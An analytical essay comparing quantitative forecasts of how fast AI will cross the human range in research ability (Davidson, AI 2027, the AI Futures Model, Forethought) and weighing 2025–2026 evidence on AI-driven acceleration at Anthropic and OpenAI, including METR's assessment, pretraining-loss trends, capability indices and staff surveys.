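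Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random between conservative and aggressive values. The median crossing took 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and another tenth more than 12.5. The median is shorter than 5 years partly because Davidson rejected draws in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which reduced the median width to 3.3 OOMs. Crossing that width would take 6.6 years at the constant 0.5 OOM a year from Davidson's simpler calculation.

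The 2.9 years refer to tasks across the whole economy. For tasks in software and hardware research, the median is 4.3 years, even though these tasks may be easier to automate. By the time AI can do 20% of all economic tasks, it may already have automated most research tasks, so the economy-wide count starts when AI is already helping research a lot. Counting from 20% of research tasks includes the slower period before that and better matches the human range in AI research.

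After allowing for delays and other factors missing from the model, Davidson put the median crossing time for research tasks at 5 years. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives similar odds for AI research, with about a 10% chance of crossing in under a year, 30% in under three years and 70% in under ten.

Some of these inputs are now out of date. Davidson assumed that software efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years, or 0.12 OOM a year, and called this conservative. If software instead adds 0.5 OOM a year, as in the running example, human investment alone would cross 4 OOMs in less than 5 years instead of 8, so feedback could save fewer years.

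### How the model spreads tasks over the range

The model also uses the effective compute AI needs to do 5%, 10% or 50% of tasks. Its code derives all of these levels from the gap in effective compute between the 20% and 100% levels. If that gap is G OOMs, AI can do half of all tasks at 4G/7 OOMs below the 100% level, and 5% of them at 9.5G/7 OOMs below it.

This means that, oddly, evidence that the hardest tasks need more compute can lower the code's compute requirement for easy tasks. The best guess is that AI needs 10<sup>36</sup> operations, using 2020 algorithms, to do every task, and 10<sup>32</sup> to do 20% of them. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much, while the 20% level stays the same. The gap widens from 4 to 7 orders of magnitude, and the code lowers the requirement for doing 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12. Investors in the simulation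 then start increasing their spending about two and a half years sooner.

There is some reason to link the levels below 20% to the gap. If tasks are spread widely above the 20% level, they may be spread widely below it too. But new evidence about the hardest tasks need not tell us anything about the easiest ones. Crossing the 7 OOMs takes about 8.6 years in the original code and 11 years in an alternative version that makes the levels below 20% independent of the gap. The alternative also raises the requirement for doing half of all tasks from 10<sup>35</sup> to about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> operations, so AI help arrives later in the crossing. With the best-guess inputs, that requirement is the same in both versions.

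A related objection concerns Davidson's argument that, for a fixed difficulty of full automation, a slower crossing means full automation arrives sooner, because a wider gap puts the first useful AI systems earlier and these speed up everything afterwards. That is true in the model if nothing else changes, but whatever makes the crossing slow in practice might also make AI less helpful along the way. Full automation arrives later if one widens the gap to 7 OOMs, makes unautomated tasks a tighter bottleneck, and stops companies from compensating for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer.

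Davidson also finds it hard to get a crossing of more than ten years from the model unless full automation is very difficult. But the model leaves out training data and investors' incentives, which Davidson lists as limitations. A shortage of good data could make the crossing take that long if it stalled progress on later tasks and investors lost interest, so the model's results are little evidence against a slow crossing of this kind.

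### From the best coder to the best researcher

The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast starts higher in the range, with AI that matches the best human coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path from there to superintelligence into three steps. For each step, they estimate how long humans would take without AI and how much AI speeds up the work, with the speedup rising along the way.

Only the first step, to AI that matches the best human researcher, lies inside the human range. The second step ends with an AI that is ahead of the best researcher by twice as much as the best researcher is ahead of the company's median researcher. The third step ends with an AI that has a similar lead in every kind of cognitive work.

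| Step | People alone | Multiplier, start to end | Time at starting multiplier | Time as multiplier rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best coder to best researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 10 months | 5 months |
| To superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 9 months | 4 months |
| To general superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 5 months | 2 months |

The last column shows the crossing-time integral calculated from the central estimates, assuming the multiplier rises by a constant percentage with each equal step of progress. The results are close to the simulated medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. Keeping the multiplier at 5 for the whole path would give a forecast of 24 years instead of about one. Within the human range, the same mistake adds only about five months, because the multiplier has less time to rise.

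The later steps rest on long extrapolations. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that people have done about 10 years' worth of research by the time AI matches the median researcher, and would need 5 more to reach the best. Total research effort then grows by a factor of 1.5. The step to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5<sup>2</sup> = 2.25:

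15 × 2.25 − 15 ≈ 19 years.

If people needed 10 years instead of 5 to get from the median to the best, the same method would give 60 years. The 80% interval for this step runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

The multiplier of 25 is also partly a guess. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of the computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work depends more on compute. They calculated that making every researcher 30 times as fast would then make progress only 7 times as fast. Keeping the 60% figure would have roughly doubled that result. Further estimates for having more researchers, better researchers and less variety among them brought the total to 26. A separate list of possible speed-ups gave 417, which they rejected as too high.

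### Research taste

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replaced that forecast with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a single simulation that starts from the present. It models coding separately from *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less once experiments have to wait for chips, but better taste gets more out of each experiment.

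With median inputs, the new model moves the arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five extra years to AI speeding up research less before that point. In the earlier model, AI that doubled research speed would have doubled the growth of software efficiency indefinitely, as if ideas never became harder to find. That model also overestimated how much AI would help partway to the superhuman coder. Adding experiment compute as an input accounts for about one more year, slower growth in chips and staff for another, and changes to other estimates for the rest.

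After full automation, progress can speed up through better taste alone if each gain in effective compute improves taste enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This happens in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, if only taste improves, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take 11 months in the *AI 2027* forecast and 30 months in the median case.

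A run can still be fast without this kind of acceleration, because computing power keeps growing and better coding still helps a little. With the parameters Lifland chose, 26% of simulations go from full automation of coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% in less than three years. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the AI Futures Project had left out AI's help with chipmaking and the wider economy.

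The date at which AI automates coding was sensitive to a different input. The model extrapolated METR's time horizon for AI tasks, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the date could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one parameter, for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. The paper's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33, but it treats taste and engineering as one skill, so it cannot forecast what happens after AI surpasses the best researchers.

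In a later revision, the AI Futures Project gave most weight to *coding uplift*, how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The simplest version extrapolates the excess of uplift over 1. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that AI will have automated coding when uplift reaches 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

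The same calculation gives 9 months if uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, and the excess doubles every three and a half months. It gives 44 months if uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers something like a lower bound, and the excess doubles every five months. An error in measuring today's uplift can therefore change the estimate more than anything the simulation adds about later feedback.

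The revision also requires software improvements to go through a training run before they make AI more capable, which slows progress after coding is automated. The old code also counted some AI help twice, because it treated today's progress as if people alone had produced it. In the other direction, Lifland raised the estimate of how quickly AI acquires taste by about a tenth after seeing early results from a new test of it. Lifland also now assumes that the best researcher gets 4 times as much from each experiment as the median one, up from 3.7.

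Forecast dates have become earlier again. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. But an earlier date does not by itself mean a shorter crossing, since AI may have started higher in the range than the forecasters thought.

### After AI research is fully automated

The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, and it holds computing power fixed from then on. Each copy is only as capable as the person it replaces, so the first part of the simulation may still lie inside the human range, between the company's typical researchers and its best ones, and the rest lies beyond it.

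Forethought estimates a 57% chance that at least three years' worth of progress at recent rates will happen within one year, and an 18% chance that ten years' worth will. The chances of the same amounts of progress happening within four months are 41% and 12%. Effective compute has recently grown by about 1 OOM a year, so three years of progress is about 3 OOMs, the same distance as in the running example.

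The simulation draws four inputs at random:

- The initial speed-up is between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, are between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can improve by 6 to 16 OOMs before it reaches its limits.
- Doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast, with a median of 1.2.

After each doubling of software, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero at the limit. The length of each doubling relative to the one before is

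2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup>,

where p is the elasticity of research speed with respect to the number of AI researchers, with a median of 0.3. At the median values, the second doubling is about 3% shorter than the first.

With all four inputs at their medians, 3 OOMs take seven to eight months. They would take nine months if software progress stayed 8 times as fast as before. Nearly all of the reduction in time comes from the initial jump in speed, and further acceleration removes only a month or two. The table shows the results of changing one input while the others stay at their medians.

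| Input changed | Lower value | Time for 3 OOMs | Higher value | Time for 3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 2.5 years | 32 | 2 months |
| Returns to research, r | 0.6 | More than 10 years | 2.4 | 3 months |
| Distance to the limits | 6 OOMs | 10 to 12 months | 16 OOMs | 7 months |
| Elasticity p | 0.15 | 8 months | 0.6 | 6 months |

Doubling r saves about four months, but halving it makes progress slower than the constant rate of 1 OOM a year. With r at 0.6, software progress falls back to its old speed after about 1.5 OOMs and keeps slowing. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of feedback, because the constant rate includes growth in computing power and the simulation does not.

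Forethought also tested a version in which AI help builds up gradually from today's level. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year rises to 32%, probably because this version starts with higher returns to research and more room for improvement. Because the five-year length of the build-up is an assumption, this version does not show how long AI takes to cross the human range.

### Which inputs matter most

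The models differ in which inputs they calculate and which they take as given.

| | Davidson | Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI Futures Project | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | AI can do 20% of tasks | Best human coder | The present | Full automation of AI research |
| Width | 4 OOMs | 4 years of human-only work to the best researcher | Fitted to trends in coding, revenue and research taste | 6 to 16 OOMs to software limits |
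| Timing of AI help | Half of tasks after 1.7 OOMs | Fivefold at the start, 25-fold at the top of the range | Coding first, then taste | Median eightfold from the start |
| Returns to research | r of 1.25 for software | Each doubling of the multiplier 30% shorter | Each doubling 20% longer with taste alone | r of 1.2, falling over time |
| Experiment compute | Can limit software research | Included in the multipliers | A separate input | Half the weight in research |
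| Total computing power | Grows | Fixed | Grows | Fixed |

Width matters most at the bottom of the range, where growth is still close to the human-only rate. When Davidson varies one input at a time, width ranks second in importance. The total compute needed for full automation ranks first, partly because it also limits the width. Lowering its median from 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> operations cuts the median crossing time from 2.9 to 1.7 years for economic tasks, but only from 4.3 to 3.7 years for research tasks. The penalty for having many researchers work at once ranks third, and the returns to software research rank fourth.

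Near the top of the range, the crossing time depends more on how much AI already speeds up research than on the width of the range. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's first step, the starting multiplier of 5 accounts for most of the time saved. Doubling both the human-only time and the multipliers would leave the crossing time unchanged.

The weight of experiment compute matters in every model, mainly because it limits how much a given amount of labour speeds up research. Under Forethought's definition, full automation multiplies research labour by 900. If labour and compute have equal weight, and the extra copies duplicate some of each other's work, research speeds up by a factor of about 15. If labour had a weight of only a third, the factor would be 6. If experiment compute were the only input to software research, AI researchers would add nothing and there would be no software feedback.

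### Measured inputs and guesses

The best-measured inputs are past growth in computing power, software efficiency and research spending. Davidson fitted the returns to hardware research to historical data, but described the software data as massively uncertain. The width is a guess based on comparisons between AI models, between animal brains and between people. The AI Futures Project has somewhat more direct evidence for how quickly research taste improves, because it looked at how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures, but it has to assume research taste will follow a similar path.

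Estimates of the initial speed-up come mostly from small surveys. In interviews, five researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be with the 900-fold increase in labour. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5, which Forethought converts to 10 times for software alone. When the researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the combined figure for software was 28 times. Forethought chose a lower median estimate of 8 times, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easiest improvements.

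Forethought derives its r of 1.2 by adjusting a measured value. Data on computer vision give 1.4, which Forethought doubles to 2.8 to account for capability gains and then raises to 4 for improvements made after initial training. It lowers the figure to 3 because experiment compute no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer find easy improvements at ever larger scales, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before full automation. Without the doubling for capability gains, the same steps would give 0.6, and the next 3 OOMs would take more than ten years instead of seven or eight months.

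## Measured acceleration inside AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The simulations depend on guesses about how much AI speeds up research. Two better sources of evidence appeared in November 2026. After almost three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. OpenAI published a measure on which its models have improved several times as fast since early 2026 as they did before. Progress has therefore probably sped up while AI is still inside the human range, but it is much less certain how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

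### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member declined a job offer that Anthropic made during this period, and a colleague reviewed that person's work because of the offer.

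The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Such an index estimates how difficult each test is and how capable each model is from which models do well on which tests. The data included scores for models that Anthropic never released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the assessment could place these models on the same timeline as public ones by using the day most employees got access. That is also roughly when a model can start helping to build its successor.

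Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how test difficulty is distributed, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

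Most of the team concluded, partly from evidence they could not publish, that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, gives the new trend as 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. If AECI points are equivalent to ECI points, and about 15 points correspond to one OOM of effective compute, growth has risen from 1 OOM a year to 1.9. Crossing 3 OOMs would then take 1.6 years instead of three, even if growth sped up no further. This conversion is rough because the two scales may not match.

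### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence its staff found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers speed up.

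The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful because they could have shown directly whether software progress had sped up. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Outsiders can examine the AECI trend, but they have to rely largely on the assessors' judgement of AI's role in it.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above twofold. One of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

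In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, the company's policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI.

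The AECI comparison uses a different baseline. Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly before late 2025. If so, progress could be twice as fast as in that period and still less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff think other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic employees disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

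These figures imply a growth multiplier of about 1.6. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9, and 20% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.18, would have happened without AI. AI help therefore makes progress 1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times as fast. The table gives the multiplier for other combinations.

| Rise in pace | AI causes 50% of the increase | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
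| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

If AI's share is below 50%, as Tadepalli calculates, the multiplier is at most about 1.3. All these figures are slightly too low if AI was already helping before October 2025.

AI mostly helps people do research rather than doing it alone. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though staff saw early signs of such contributions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

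### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. *Pretraining loss* measures its remaining error, as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure in "Perplexity and Intelligence". (Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss.)

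Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. If the figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that models give the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by 17%. Loss falls more in nine months at the new rate than in three and a half years at the old one.

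Under standard scaling laws, each order of magnitude of effective compute lowers loss by less than the one before. Progress should therefore slow gradually when effective compute grows steadily, which makes a sevenfold speed-up more striking. But the earlier period was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had little advantage in pretraining over GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Sustained improvement began with GPT-5.3.

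In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw proposes an explanation that does not require AI feedback. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then do several larger training runs in quick succession, using compute it had not yet put into pretraining.

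If the company released a backlog, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either slope. That average is about 0.046 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate instead of seven times. gw treats the backlog as the null hypothesis but doesn't claim that it is definitely true. Strong evidence against it would require loss to keep falling quickly after the backlog had run out.

The measurements may also be imperfect. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how newer models divide text into pieces. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

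### Why loss and capability give different answers

Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. At 15 points per order of magnitude of compute, a 22-point gain is equivalent to using about thirty times the compute.

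OpenAI's models therefore improved greatly during the years when their loss barely changed. For the same reason, a sevenfold speedup in pretraining progress does not imply a sevenfold speedup in overall progress. Kaplan (2026) also published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but listed the omission of reinforcement learning as one of the measure's drawbacks.

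The broader indices have not shown the same break as OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from three METR researchers that could explain the difference. Models may differ in how well they turn additional output into better answers, so a model with better pretraining might gain less than expected on tests that allow long reasoning.

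### The Epoch index in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers models from many companies and extends back several years. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. On a separate measure, the length of software tasks that AI can complete began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

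The evidence for another break in 2026 is weaker. In Epoch AI's data, the record rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 15 points a year. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which puts the rate since March at about 23 points a year. But the previous record was 169, and the same calculation with that score gives only 15. The apparent acceleration therefore comes entirely from one release, and whether it lasts won't be clear until later models are scored.

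Anthropic's figures on task length are similarly sensitive to the choice of models. Anthropic says that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete now doubles every four months, down from every seven. In its examples, a model from March 2024 could complete four-minute tasks, a model from a year later could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a model from a year after that could complete 12-hour tasks. The first gain is about 22-fold and the second is eightfold, so growth across these three models slowed.

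Tests are also running out of hard tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say this about tests of the abilities most relevant to AI research. When a model passes nearly every task, a much better successor can score only slightly higher, which could hide an acceleration.

### Staff surveys and developer trials

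Anthropic's staff have reported much larger speed-ups than these indices show. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites a February 2026 survey in which the median reported speed-up from Claude Opus 4.6 was 2 times. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce 4 times as much as they would without AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. In October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average.

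These figures describe people's own work, not the pace of the company's progress. They also come from different groups answering different questions, so the rise from 2 to 12 doesn't reliably show a trend. People who use AI heavily may be more likely to vote in an informal poll.

METR had already criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. The larger March poll fixed only the sample size.

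The best-known evidence that people misjudge such gains is METR's early-2025 trial, in which sixteen experienced developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They worked on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Their tools are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026, but staff may still misjudge their own gains.

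METR measured developers' speed again in 2026 with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to take on tasks they might have to do without AI. If the people and tasks that benefit most from AI drop out, the trial underestimates the speed-up. Surveys probably overestimate it, so the true figure may lie between the two estimates.

Records of AI use avoid errors of memory, but they do not measure research output. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code has this limitation, as does OpenAI's report that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold. An agent that runs a thousand useless experiments raises OpenAI's figure as much as one that runs a thousand useful ones.

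### Explanations other than AI feedback

One unusually large model could have made Anthropic's trend look steeper. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, and Todd inferred from this that it was about five times as large. On Anthropic's index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought chance or a one-off increase in training compute explained this better than AI help did, because an uplift of 1.6 would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

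Later models weaken the explanation that progress jumped once at Mythos and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this explanation could fit the public models alone, but not the internal models. Including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos also fits the data quite well if progress then continues at 1.63 times its earlier slope, so part of the 1.9 may come from a one-time jump.

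New training methods are harder to rule out as an explanation. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the speed of progress roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Few people credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

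This fits the assessors' view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with Anthropic's release of a reasoning model in February 2025, months before the break, although the company may not have scaled up the new training until later. A new training method could produce a faster but steady trend, whereas feedback should keep accelerating progress as the models improve, unless ideas get harder to find at the same rate.

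Training aimed at the tests could raise scores more than it improves AI's ability to do research. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of the four measures it examined, WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on tasks like this.

Test results can also overstate the value of the work. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code changes written by AI agents that passed the tests in a standard benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these changes.

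The choice of scale also affects this index. If each new model solves the next hardest set of tasks, a researcher who assumes equal gaps in difficulty between the sets will see steady progress, while one who assumes growing gaps will see acceleration. The estimate for Anthropic can therefore fall to 1.1 or rise to 2.9 from the same underlying scores.

Several of these objections could be partly right at once, but none makes feedback unlikely. A growth multiplier of 1.3 to 1.6 is a reasonable reading of the public evidence on Anthropic. There is no comparable estimate for OpenAI.

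### A doubled pace without self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that AI's contribution was still below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. This is compatible with progress having doubled in speed, because the threshold depends on how much the next improvement adds rather than how much AI already helps.

Both can be true if the loop still depends on growth in people and chips. By the earlier formula, such a loop makes software progress 1/(1 − φr) times as fast in the long run, where φ is AI's weight in research labour and r is the returns to research. If software is half of total growth, doubling the total requires software progress to triple. That happens when φr is two-thirds, but self-sustaining acceleration requires φr to exceed 1. A company could therefore stay at twice its old pace for as long as it kept adding people and chips,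 but it would slow down if it stopped.

Anthropic's surveys provide another rough check. Reported uplift tripled from 4 to 12 between March and October 2026. At 29 index points a year, AI models gained about 17 points in those seven months, so each point raised reported productivity by about 7%. That is below the earlier estimate of 9% and well below the 15% that the model requires when r is 1, but close to the 8% it requires when r is 1.9. Differences between the surveys and the two indices make this check very weak, but the larger self-reported gains alone do not show that the company has passed the threshold.

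### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace already implies a perhaps tenfold labour uplift, and better models should raise it further. Cotra considers the assessment the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years and says it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

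A simple calculation, which is not Cotra's own model, can produce a forecast of one year. Suppose the pace doubled smoothly over the year to October 2026, and each further doubling takes the same amount of progress as the last. Because the pace has doubled, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. These times add up to one year, however far away superintelligence is.

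The result changes a lot if the pace rises more slowly. The table starts at twice the old pace. It uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates that people would need 4 years to get from the best AI coder to the best AI researcher, and about 19 more to reach a superintelligent researcher.

| Progress needed to double the pace again, in years at the old pace | Time to cover 4 years of old-pace progress | Time to cover 23 years |
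|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.9 years | 1.0 year |
| 2 | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Pace never rises again | 2.0 years | 11.5 years |

The time to match the best researcher varies by a factor of about two, but the time to superintelligence varies by a factor of more than ten. A forecaster can therefore reject the extrapolation to superintelligence and still expect AI to reach the top of the human range quickly.

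The extrapolation assumes that AI caused most of the speed-up and that its help keeps growing as models improve. It also assumes that the extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and that a shortage of compute for experiments does not cancel much of the gain.

The public measurements do not establish that the pace of progress is still rising. If the pace had doubled smoothly over the year, Anthropic would have made about 1.4 years' worth of progress at the old rate. Bot Mutiny's summary gives a figure of roughly two years, which fits a quick rise in late 2025 followed by a steady pace better than it fits a smooth doubling. But the AECI estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with both.
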